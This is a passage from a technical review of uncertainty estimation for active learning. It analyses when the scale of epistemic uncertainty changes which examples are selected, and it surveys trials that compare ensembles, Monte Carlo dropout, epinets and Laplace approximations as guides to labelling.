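All four estimators can get the scale of epistemic uncertainty badly wrong. Whether this error wastes labels depends on the acquisition function and how the developer uses its scores.

### When scale is irrelevant

Suppose an acquisition function gives each candidate *x* a score $s(x)$, and annotators label the *k* candidates with the highest scores. Let *g* be any strictly increasing function. Leaving ties aside,

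$$s(x) > s(x') \iff g(s(x)) > g(s(x')),$$

so every candidate has the same number of rivals above it before and after the transformation, and the top *k* stay the same. Ranking by variance selects the same examples as ranking by standard deviation. An ensemble whose variances are all a hundred times too small selects the same examples as one whose variances are right.

The argument extends to a whole labelling run. The same examples get the same labels, and retraining on them from the same random seed gives the same model, which then selects the same next batch. The function *g* could even change between rounds without affecting the final model.

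This is why Azizi and colleagues say that only the ranking matters in active learning. They add that methods with good relative uncertainty "often suffice" even when miscalibrated. They did not test this in active learning, which they list as future work; their experiments concern prediction intervals on 17 regression datasets. By contrast, the rule in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) selects the examples with the worst estimated calibration first and uses uncertainty only to break ties.

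Azizi and colleagues describe three corrections consistent with the argument: multiplying every uncertainty by a constant, adding a constant to each, and fitting an increasing curve (isotonic calibration). A fitted curve can have flat stretches, though, which create ties. Histogram binning makes this worse by replacing all the scores in a range with one value, so the choice among tied examples is effectively random.

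CLEAR can change how inputs rank by total uncertainty. It adds aleatoric uncertainty to $\lambda$ times epistemic uncertainty and fits $\lambda$ to held-out data. Suppose one input has aleatoric uncertainty 3 and epistemic uncertainty 1, while another has 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 4 and 3, but with $\lambda = 3$ they are 6 and 7. Changing $\lambda$ would not affect a rule that ranks by epistemic uncertainty alone.

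The proof assumes that the same *g* is applied to every candidate's finished score. But developers usually rescale something earlier in the calculation, such as a network's outputs or the covariance of its weights, and this may change the order of the scores.

### Temperature and the number of classes

A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a classifier, divides every logit by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 makes predictions more confident.

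With two classes, entropy depends only on the gap between the two logits, and it falls as the gap grows. Dividing every gap by the same *T* preserves their order, so the entropy ranking can't change.

This can fail with as few as three classes. Suppose one photograph shows either a cat or a lynx but almost certainly not a dog, and another probably shows a cat but could show any of the three.

| Photograph | Probabilities at *T* = 1 | Entropy (nats) | Probabilities at *T* = 0.5 | Entropy (nats) |
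|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or lynx | 0.499, 0.499, 0.002 | 0.706 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000 | 0.693 |
| Probably a cat | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.950 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.600 |

The probable-cat photograph has higher entropy than the cat-or-lynx photograph at temperature 1 but lower entropy at 0.5, and the order switches at about 0.57. Halving the temperature turns a probability ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so the prediction for the probable cat becomes much more certain. Equal probabilities stay equal, so the cat-or-lynx photograph's entropy stays close to log 2.

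At very high temperatures, entropy is approximately $\log C - \mathrm{Var}(z)/(2T^2)$, where *C* is the number of classes and $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits across them, so the ranking depends on the spread of all the logits. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends mainly on the gap between the top two. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that no scale between these extremes is canonical, so rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing the classifier's accuracy.

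*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change how examples rank by their largest logit or by the gap between their top two logits. Using either one keeps the ranking stable, but doesn't make it more useful for choosing which examples to label, because a single network's logits can't distinguish ignorance from noise.

The reversals may be uncommon in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE for three network architectures but barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. However, this result concerns ranking examples by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, while choosing what to label requires ranking them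 by how valuable their labels would be.

The guarantee for two classes also fails for ensembles if the developer applies the temperature to each member separately. Suppose two members give logits of 4 and 8 on one input and −0.2 and 0.2 on another. At temperature 1, their probabilities differ by 0.018 on the first input and 0.100 on the second. At temperature 4, the differences are 0.150 and 0.025, so any rule that ranks inputs by disagreement between the probabilities would reverse its choice.

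### Rescaling a Laplace posterior

A Laplace approximation offers several ways to change the scale of uncertainty. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) writes the variance along direction *j* in weight space as

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, $\beta$ is the weight on the data and $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance. The prior variance has most effect in flat directions, which is why retuning the prior precision could reorder candidates in the earlier example. The data weight has the opposite effect. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance about ninefold where the curvature is 99 but does nothing where it is zero.

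Tempering the whole posterior avoids this imbalance. It raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/*T*, which divides both terms of the denominator by *T*. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves for linear regression with Gaussian noise that tempering multiplies the exact posterior covariance by *T* and leaves the mean unchanged. If the model's output is linear in its weights, tempering therefore multiplies every output's standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$, so ranking by output variance gives the same order.

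Ranking by the variance of a probability may not. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier checks comments for abuse, and its uncertainty about each comment's logit is a normal distribution. A borderline comment has mean logit 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An unfamiliar comment has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The variance of the logit is always 16 times larger for the unfamiliar comment, however much we rescale. The variance of the probability behaves differently:

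| Both standard deviations multiplied by | Borderline comment | Unfamiliar comment | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00016 | 0.00009 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.035 | Unfamiliar |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Unfamiliar |

The order switches when the standard deviations are about 0.4 times their original values.

The cause is saturation in the curve $\sigma$ that turns a logit into a probability. The curve is more than five times as steep at 0 as at 3, and nearly flat further out. When the standard deviations are small, the variance of the probability is roughly the slope squared times the variance of the logit, so little of the unfamiliar comment's uncertainty carries over to the probability where the curve is flat. When the standard deviations are large, most sampled probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. At ten times the original spread, only 12% of the unfamiliar comment's sampled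 logits lie between −3 and 3, compared with 45% of the borderline comment's, so the unfamiliar comment's sampled probabilities differ more from one another.

BALD ranks the unfamiliar comment above the borderline one at all three scales, so changing the scale doesn't reverse every score's ranking of this pair. But BALD's ranking would also reverse if the unfamiliar comment's mean logit were 5. The borderline comment would then score higher at the smallest scale (0.0003 against 0.0001), and the unfamiliar comment would score higher at the largest (0.61 against 0.45).

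The same choice between two variances arises for reward models. Disagreement between heads can be measured on the preference probability or on the difference in reward, and both remove the arbitrary constant in each head's reward. Uniformly rescaling the rewards can change how comparisons rank by variance in the probability, but not how they rank by variance in the reward difference. However, ranking by variance in the reward difference can prioritize a comparison whose winner is obvious but whose margin is unknown.

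### Rules that use the size of the uncertainty

Some rules are meant to find the best option as well as to gain information. An upper confidence bound rule, also used in preference learning, chooses the candidate with the highest $r(x) + \beta u(x)$, where $r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\beta$ is a constant that the user sets. Suppose a safe candidate has $r = 1.0$ and $u = 0.2$, and a speculative one has $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.6$. With $\beta = 1$, the bounds are 1.2 and 1.1, so the rule picks the safe candidate. If the estimator doubles every $u$, the bounds become 1.4 and 1.7, and the rule picks the speculative candidate even though the ranking by uncertainty is the same.

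Azizi and colleagues argue that such rules depend more on relative than on absolute uncertainty, because adding the same constant to every prediction doesn't change the selection. But multiplying every *u* by a constant can change it. A better defence is that the user can halve $\beta$ to compensate for a doubled *u*. This works as long as *u* is off by the same factor throughout the run. If the uncertainty of a dropout network with a fixed rate doesn't fall as labels accumulate, the right $\beta$ changes from round to round.

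Thompson sampling draws one model from the posterior and chooses the candidate with the highest reward under that model. If the two candidates' rewards are independent and normally distributed, it chooses the speculative one 21% of the time. Doubling both standard deviations raises this to 35%, and halving them lowers it to 6%. The correlation between the rewards also matters, because if both had the same spread and always rose and fell together, Thompson sampling would choose the safe candidate every time.

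A fixed threshold depends on scale even more directly. *RewardUQ* counts a reward model's prediction as confident when the intervals $r \pm \beta u$ for the two responses don't overlap. For rewards of 2 and 1, with $\beta = 1$ and both uncertainties equal to 0.4, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. Doubling the uncertainties makes the intervals overlap, so a developer who buys labels only for unconfident comparisons would now buy one for this comparison.

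A badly chosen threshold can also make it impossible to rank the candidates. The acquisition function in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) treats two models drawn from the posterior as equivalent if they are closer than a threshold. In its experiments on MNIST handwritten digits, too large a threshold made every pair equivalent, so all the candidates scored zero and accuracy improved slowly. The method was otherwise robust to the threshold. Shrinking the posterior's spread would have the same effect as raising the threshold.

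Deciding when to stop labelling also depends on the scale of the uncertainty estimates. Heiss and colleagues suggest comparing total epistemic with total aleatoric uncertainty on unseen inputs. More labels are the better choice if epistemic uncertainty dominates, but measuring more features of each input may help more if aleatoric uncertainty does. An error in either estimate can reverse this advice even if it doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

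The correction can be large. In the CLEAR experiments on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with about 80 features, the fitted $\lambda$ was 14.45 and the corrected ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty was 7.7. Dividing out $\lambda$ gives an uncorrected ratio of about 0.5, so without the correction, noise would have seemed the larger source of uncertainty.

However, even the corrected ratio is a poor guide to how much additional data would help. With a fifth of the training data, the ratio rose to 250, which implies that nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic. Yet using the full training set lowered CLEAR's quantile loss, a combined measure of interval width and coverage, by only 5%. CLEAR chooses $\lambda$ to produce good intervals, and that value may not put epistemic uncertainty on its true scale.

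Randomised selection can depend on scale, on ratios or only on order. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, propose drawing a batch at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to enter it. They give three versions, in which the chance of drawing candidate *i* is proportional to

$$e^{\beta s_i} \;\text{(softmax)}, \qquad s_i^{\beta} \;\text{(power)}, \qquad r_i^{-\beta} \;\text{(soft-rank)},$$

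where $s_i$ is its score, $r_i$ its rank and $\beta$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Take two candidates with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Under softmax with $\beta = 5$, the odds of drawing the higher-scoring one first are 2.7 to 1, and doubling both scores raises them to 7.4 to 1. Under the power version with $\beta = 1$, the odds are 2 to 1 before and after the doubling, but squaring the scores makes them 4 to 1. Soft-rank with $\beta = 1$ gives 2 to 1 in every case.

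Kirsch and colleagues recommend the power version for BALD and entropy because it never draws a candidate with a score of zero. They suggest soft-rank when the order of the scores is reliable but their values are not. They expect soft-rank to do worse when the values are accurate, because it discards the information in them.

### Batches and joint predictions

The reason to randomise is that scores go out of date. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 20 MNIST digits, then added labels and recomputed the scores. The ranking moved further from the original as they added more labels, and it changed most among the top-scoring candidates. Selecting the top *k* at once assumes that the ranking stays the same as labels are added.

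Duplicates show what can go wrong. Suppose an ensemble has four equal groups of members, which give these probabilities for the positive class:

| Photograph | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Copy of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

With a budget of two labels, selecting by individual scores picks A and its copy. But A's label already shows which half of the ensemble is more likely to be right, so the copy's label adds little information. C's label helps settle a different disagreement.

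BatchBALD, the acquisition function that *BatchBALD* introduces, scores the batch as a whole. It uses the mutual information between all the labels together and the parameters:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \theta) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y_i \mid \theta].$$

BatchBALD keeps the sum from BALD but uses the joint entropy $H[y_1, \dots, y_b]$, which is lower when the model expects the labels to agree. Adding the individual BALD scores counts the shared information twice. For A and its copy, the individual scores total 0.74 nats, but the joint score is 0.51. For A and C, both figures are 0.56, so BatchBALD chooses A and C.

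No transformation of the individual scores could reproduce this choice. A photograph D on which the four groups give 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 would have the same average prediction, variance and BALD score as the copy of A. But D would add 0.37 nats when chosen alongside A, while the copy would add only 0.15. This difference comes entirely from which members disagree with each other, and only the joint predictions contain that information.

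Searching every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD builds one greedily. It starts with the best single candidate, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Because each addition brings diminishing returns, the greedy batch is guaranteed at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Monte Carlo dropout must apply the same masks to every input, since separate masks would destroy the correlations between predictions.

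In one experiment, the training set contained three slightly noisy copies of each MNIST digit. Selecting ten examples at a time by BALD did worse than selecting at random, while BatchBALD still performed well. BatchBALD's advantage over BALD was smaller on ordinary MNIST, where it needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. On CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs, a pretrained network reached 59% accuracy after 1,170 labels with BatchBALD and 1,330 with BALD.

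BatchBALD depends on the scale of the estimated disagreement as well as on correlations. If every probability in the table moves halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.2 becomes 0.35, the individual ranking stays the same. But the joint score is now 0.15 for A and its copy and 0.13 for A and C, so BatchBALD picks the duplicates. When the estimated disagreement is small, each label seems to provide so little information that a repeat is worth almost as much as the original. An estimator that ranks every candidate correctly but understates epistemic uncertainty can therefore cause BatchBALD to pick duplicates.

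The joint entropy also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with batch size. *BatchBALD* calculates it exactly for about the first four examples and then estimates it by sampling. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers a faster approximation for large batches. In timings by Kirsch and colleagues on a pool of 10,000 examples, BatchBALD took over nine minutes to select 10 examples and more than eight hours to select 500, while randomised selection took 0.2 seconds in both cases.

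The randomised rules were also almost as good as BatchBALD on a version of MNIST with repeated digits, and better after tuning $\beta$. They use no information about correlations, but they avoid filling a batch with copies because they don't always take the highest scores. Accurate joint predictions are one way to prevent wasted labels, but this result suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without them.

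A selection rule may need joint predictions even when it chooses only one input to label. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) scores a candidate by the mutual information between its label and the label of an input the model will be used on. Suppose users will only ask about photographs like C. Photograph A has the highest BALD score, but its EPIG score is zero because the ensemble's disagreements about A and C are unrelated, so A's label gives no information about C's. If users asked about copies of A instead, its EPIG score would be 0.22 nats.

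*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general theoretical argument for joint predictions. In one example, an agent chooses among *K* actions. All but one give a reward according to the toss of a fair coin, while the last either always gives a reward or never does, with equal probability. The predicted chance of a reward is 50% for every action, so an agent that has only these separate predictions can't tell which action to test. On average, it needs a number of attempts proportional to *K* to find the best policy. An agent that can predict two rewards jointly knows that the last action's results will always match, so it can try that action once and learn whether it always gives a reward.

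They also prove a guarantee for a form of Thompson sampling. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If the agent's joint predictions over $\tau$ rounds of outcomes are within $\epsilon$ of the exact ones, measured by KL divergence, then the expected regret per step, averaged over *T* steps, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}.$$

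The first term shrinks over time, but the second, which comes from errors in the joint predictions, doesn't. The bound is loose. With ten actions and $\tau = 10$, the term $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ alone is 2.2 per step, although the loss per step can't exceed 1 when payouts are between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires joint predictions over 5,000 rounds. The theorem shows that very good joint predictions are sufficient for good decisions in this setting. It doesn't show how much a moderate error worsens those decisions, and it doesn't cover choosing labels from a pool.

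Ordinary test losses can hide these errors. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared methods on single predictions and on joint predictions of ten labels, and the joint predictions revealed clear differences between the methods. In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022), Kirsch, Kossen and Gal argue that the loss on single predictions is the right measure for a model that will stay fixed, while the joint loss measures how well a model would adapt as labels arrive. BatchBALD and the batch version of EPIG both use joint predictions to anticipate that adaptation without retraining. But the 2022 paper's first experiments, with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, raised doubts about whether current estimators can anticipate it well in networks with many parameters.

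### Requirements by rule

In the table, "scale" means that an error in the size of the uncertainty can change the selection even if the error preserves the ranking of candidates by uncertainty. For the rules that take the top *k*, whether the selection changes depends on which quantity the developer rescales.

| Selection rule | Is order enough? | Does scale matter? | Do correlations between inputs matter? |
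|---|---|---|---|
| Top *k*, rescaling the finished score | Yes | No | No |
| Top *k* by largest logit or logit gap, changing the temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Top *k* by entropy, changing the temperature | With two classes | With three or more classes | No |
| Top *k* by probability variance or BALD, rescaling the posterior | No | Yes | No |
| Soft-rank sampling | Yes | No | No |
| Power sampling | No | Only the ratios between scores | No |
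| Softmax sampling | No | Yes | No |
| Upper confidence bound | No | Yes, unless the user retunes $\beta$ | No |
| Thompson sampling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling threshold or stopping rule | No | Yes | No |
| EPIG | No | Yes | Yes, with the inputs that matter to users |
| BatchBALD | No | Yes | Yes, within the batch |

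## Trials that compare the estimators as guides to labelling

Changing the estimator in an active-learning trial usually changes both the examples people label and the model being tested. An ensemble averages several networks, so it tends to predict better than a single network trained on the same labels. If the ensemble scores higher, the reason may be the examples it selected or the averaging. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing each model with a copy trained on randomly chosen examples, or by training one estimator's model on the examples another estimator selected.

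### Image classifiers

Ensembles outperformed the alternatives in the best-known early trial, *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, 2018). It compared ensembles of five networks with a single ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout with 25 passes per image. The main test trained DenseNet-121, a deep image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each run started with 500 labels, added 2,000 per round, chosen from a random subset of 20,000 images, and stopped at 14,500. Beluch and colleagues ran every experiment five times.

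The ensemble and the dropout network both used the variation ratio as their acquisition function. This is the share of ensemble members (or dropout passes) whose predicted class differs from the most common one. A single network makes only one prediction per example, so it used entropy. The table gives the average number of labels each model needed to reach a given accuracy, with the number under random selection in brackets.

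| Estimator | 80% accuracy | 85% accuracy | 87.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 4,718 (6,032) | 7,053 (9,613) | 9,187 (12,830) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6,255 (7,470) | 9,888 (13,248) | 13,388 (not reached) |
| Single network | 6,711 (7,661) | 9,959 (13,300) | 12,453 (not reached) |

Beluch and colleagues credit the ensemble's better uncertainty estimates, but much of its lead seems to have come from better predictions. An ensemble trained on random images reached 85% accuracy with fewer labels than the dropout network needed with active learning. Compared with random selection, active learning reduced the labels needed to reach 85% by 27% for the ensemble and by 25% each for dropout and the single network. The ensemble had a clearer advantage at 80% accuracy, where the savings were 22% for the ensemble, 16% for dropout and 12% for the single network. Averaged over most of the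 run, active learning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 percentage points for the ensemble and 2.2 for dropout. On MNIST, both gained 4.0 points.

Beluch and colleagues also trained each estimator on the images the other had selected, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. A dropout network trained on the ensemble's images did almost as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on dropout's images did only slightly better than dropout. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage came mainly from its choice of images after all. However, the methods differed little on this network, so the result may not explain the large gap on DenseNet.

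Further experiments on the smaller network help explain dropout's disadvantage. Giving every ensemble member the same starting weights lowered the ensemble's accuracy. Shrinking the members to the average number of units that dropout leaves active lowered it further, to roughly dropout's level. Showing every member the training images in the same order made almost no difference.

The winning ensemble ranked images very coarsely. With five members and ten classes, the variation ratio can take only five values, from 0 to 0.8, so many of the 20,000 candidates in each round must have had the same score. Dropout, with 25 passes, could make finer distinctions but did worse. When a developer labels a tenth of the candidates at a time, getting the right images into the top group seems to matter more than ordering them exactly within it.

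The ensemble was also better calibrated than dropout while labels were scarce, but the difference mostly disappeared as labels accumulated. After three rounds, the negative log-likelihood was 0.029 for the ensemble, 0.044 for dropout and 0.114 for the single network. Dropout's probabilities were much better than the single network's, but it needed less than 1% fewer labels to reach 85% accuracy and more labels to reach 87.5%. Dropout and the single network used different acquisition functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, but it gives little reason to think that better calibration saved labels.

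In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) studied which images dropout selects for labelling. On MNIST they started with 20 labels and added ten per round up to 1,000, using 100 dropout passes per image and averaging over three runs. Dropout selected far more of some digits than others, especially in the first 100 labels.

That would make sense if the favoured digits were harder to recognise. To check, Pop and Fulop trained the same architecture on all 60,000 training images and ranked the test images by how uncertain this model was about them. It was not especially uncertain about the digits that dropout had favoured, and the extra examples hadn't made the actively trained model better at recognising them. Their explanation is that dropout masks explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, which leaves the network overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Choosing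 ten images at a time by their individual scores may also have contributed, because similar images tend to have similar scores.

As a remedy, Pop and Fulop combined the two estimators in an ensemble of three dropout networks. With BALD as the acquisition function, this combined ensemble beat an ordinary ensemble of three on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the ordinary ensemble beat a single dropout network. The combined ensemble was also better calibrated than the ordinary one on MNIST. But Pop and Fulop measured calibration at the end of the runs, after each model had trained on the data it had selected, so the better calibration may be a result of better training data rather than its cause.

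Rakesh and Jain (2021), in *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning*, replied that Beluch and colleagues' ensembles had outperformed only one kind of Bayesian network. Rakesh and Jain's alternative learns a mean and a variance for each weight, under a prior that includes dropout as a special case. They compared it with dropout and with ensembles of five networks on several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they began with 1,000 labels and added 250 per round until they had about 20,000.

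Rakesh and Jain's result depended heavily on how they retrained the models. When they started each round from the previous round's weights, VGG, a deep classifier, reached about 75% accuracy with their Bayesian network, 67% with dropout and 55% with the ensemble. When they retrained VGG from scratch each round, they found no clear gap between the three. They suggest that continued training made the ensemble overfit or forget earlier data. An estimator's ranking can therefore depend on a training choice that has little to do with how it represents uncertainty.

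In this trial, the ensembles had the lowest expected calibration error, followed by dropout. The Bayesian network was often the most accurate but the worst calibrated. Temperature scaling greatly reduced its calibration error without changing its accuracy. But Rakesh and Jain treated the scaling as a step after training, so their results don't show whether recalibrating before each selection would have changed which images were selected.

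None of these three papers can show why one estimator saved more labels than another. Changing the estimator changed accuracy, calibration and the ranking of candidates together, and nobody measured how well the scores ranked images by label value. Rakesh and Jain's result is evidence against the idea that the best-calibrated estimator will also be the best guide to labelling, but it doesn't show that better ranking explains the difference.

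### Epinets on synthetic data and BERT

Osband and colleagues compared an epinet, an ensemble and dropout using the same acquisition function. They started with a synthetic problem in which a small random network assigns each input, a list of ten numbers, to one of two classes. At each step, the learner scored all 200 available training examples and trained on the one with the highest score. The researchers tested its predictions on 1,000 new examples and averaged the results over ten random problems.

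With variance as the selection rule, the epinet learned fastest, followed by the ensemble and then dropout. Selecting by BALD instead made no detectable difference to the epinet. Selecting by entropy or margin did significantly worse, both with an epinet and with an ordinary network. However, the problem suits these networks unusually well, because the network that generates the labels has the same depth and width as the networks being trained.

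The main trial fine-tuned BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, on eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The largest was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each training step drew 40 candidates at random and trained on the four with the highest scores. The candidates could include examples that were already labelled, and training on those again required no new labels. Osband and colleagues tuned each estimator on MNLI, kept those settings for the other tasks, and ran three seeds per task.

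They compared these methods with a demanding baseline, an ordinary BERT model trained on random subsets containing between 1% and 100% of the labels. For each subset size, they chose the learning rate, batch size and stopping point in hindsight. They then counted how many labels each active learner needed to match the baseline trained on all the labels.

On average over the eight tasks, the epinet needed about half the labels, whether it selected by BALD or by variance. Ensembles and dropout also needed substantially fewer labels, although Gleave and Irving had earlier reported a negative result for ensembles of language reward models. On MNLI, the epinet did best, followed by the ensemble and then dropout, as on the synthetic problem. Selecting by entropy or margin, calculated from ordinary BERT, sometimes sped up early learning, but on MNLI performance levelled off below the baseline at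 every learning rate tested.

Two controls showed that the epinet helped mainly by choosing training examples, rather than by making BERT a better model. In the first, Osband and colleagues kept the epinet but selected the examples at random. This version did much worse, and on many tasks it never reached the baseline's final accuracy. In the second, they trained BERT with an epinet in the same way as the baseline, on random subsets with tuned settings, and found no real difference from BERT without one.

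But this benefit didn't depend entirely on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. When Osband and colleagues calculated entropy and margin from the epinet's average predictions, both rules beat the baseline on MNLI, although variance did better. They explain that MNLI has one fixed label per example and little noise, so total and epistemic uncertainty rank its examples similarly. This doesn't explain why the same rules failed with ordinary BERT. Perhaps averaging over many indices makes predictions less confident where the model lacks data, which would improve both the probabilities and the ranking. The trial measured neither calibration nor ranking quality, so it can't separate these two effects.

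The acquisition function also selected which examples the model trained on, including ones that already had labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on difficult examples. Using fewer labels can't by itself explain why the epinet finished with higher accuracy than a baseline that had every label.

The tuning also limits what we can conclude from the ranking of the estimators. Of five dropout rates, only 0.1 matched the baseline on all three MNLI seeds. Ensembles of 10 did better than ensembles of 1, 3 or 30, but each training step sampled only 10 indices, which may have held back the largest ensemble. Picking four examples from a random 40 is also an easy form of selection, because the random draw provides variety. An estimator searching a huge pool would have to avoid filling its batch with outliers or near-copies.

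### Smaller differences in other language trials

Later experiments with similar models found much smaller differences. Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, added epinets to BERT-type models for Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. The Maltese dataset had 851 examples, and the others had between 25,000 and 30,000 each. They ran each configuration three times and measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right.

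BALD improved F1 over the baseline by an average of 2.32% across the configurations that used it, compared with 2.28% for entropy and 2.26% for variance. Configurations with an epinet improved by an average of 2.39%, and those without one by 1.89%. The configurations also varied in how they clustered the data and how many examples they selected in each epoch, so these averages don't isolate the epinet's effect. In a more controlled test on Turkish, adding only the epinet to a basic active learner gave an F1 of 91.14, compared with 91.06 for ordinary fine-tuning.

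No estimator had much room to do better, because the basic version could select up to 75% of the available data in every epoch. The Turkish epinet run ended up using 97.5% of the dataset, and even a perfect ranking can save very few labels when the budget covers nearly every example.

The largest improvement came on Maltese, where the best active learner raised F1 from 82.1 to 86.1 with 72% of the data. It combined BALD with clustering and selected fewer examples over time. But the test set had only about 170 examples, so the four-point gain corresponds to roughly seven examples.

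In *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning*, Tan, Du and Buntine (2023) used far fewer labels. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on news stories, medical abstracts and two sets of film reviews. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, starting with 26 labels and adding 500 more in batches of 50. Their acquisition function estimates how much a candidate's label would improve predictions on a sample of other inputs. The method then groups the best candidates into clusters and takes one from each.

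Ensembles of five and Monte Carlo dropout gave very similar results with this rule, but dropout cut training time by a factor of four to seven. Tan and colleagues hadn't expected the similar results, since earlier work had found dropout less reliable. The clustering may have helped by preventing dropout from filling a batch with similar examples. If so, a better selection rule would make up for a weaker estimator, and the ensemble's advantage over dropout on BERT wouldn't hold for every labelling system.

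### Trials that include Laplace approximations

The BERT and DistilBERT trials left out Laplace approximations, but some image benchmarks include them. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) both test last-layer Laplace, dropout and five-member ensembles in nearly the same active-learning loop. Both select examples by epistemic uncertainty and run each experiment three times.

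Even this design doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. The Laplace approximation covers only the last layer, and dropout acts only just before it, whereas the ensemble's members differ throughout the network. If the ensemble saved more labels, that could be because it represents uncertainty in more of the network. A fairer test of the Laplace approximation would compare it with an ensemble of final layers on the same fixed features, or extend it to earlier layers.

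*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods, including last-layer Laplace, ensembles and dropout, on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. On APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with many guesses of each person's age, the methods performed almost equally well in active learning. On CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 test images, the methods' active-learning ranking was stable between random seeds. That ranking differed greatly from their ranking on a separate test of how well each method identified the part of the model's error that a perfect model would avoid. The separate test was therefore a poor guide to which method would choose the best images to label.

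In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used their software library for uncertainty methods to test active learning on CIFAR-10 and a tabular dataset, with ten runs and ten rounds of 1,000 labels. Margin sampling, a simpler approach, was among the strongest methods, along with methods that recalibrate a model's probabilities. Selecting by total uncertainty also beat selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone.

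This fits poorly with the theory that removing aleatoric uncertainty should improve selection. Beluch and colleagues had also found no benefit from using only the epistemic part of dropout's uncertainty. One likely reason is that the labels are clean. If most examples have an unambiguous answer, there is little noise to remove, and errors in estimating the epistemic part can hurt selection more than separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. The strong results of recalibration methods are harder to interpret because, with more than two classes, recalibration can also change how examples are ranked.

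### Pretrained models of atoms

Research on atomistic modelling comes close to testing the Laplace approximation on pretrained models. Machine-learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Each training label requires a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing time, so researchers widely use active learning. They often choose which atomic structures to label by how much the members of an ensemble, which they call a committee, disagree.

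*Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) compares committees with scores from a single pretrained potential called MACE. One score uses the same calculation as the Bayesian linear head, but replaces the embedding with the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to its weights. A Laplace approximation gives the same score for a numerical output if we treat the network as linear near its trained weights. A structure scores highly if changing the weights could alter its prediction without much affecting the predictions for labelled structures.

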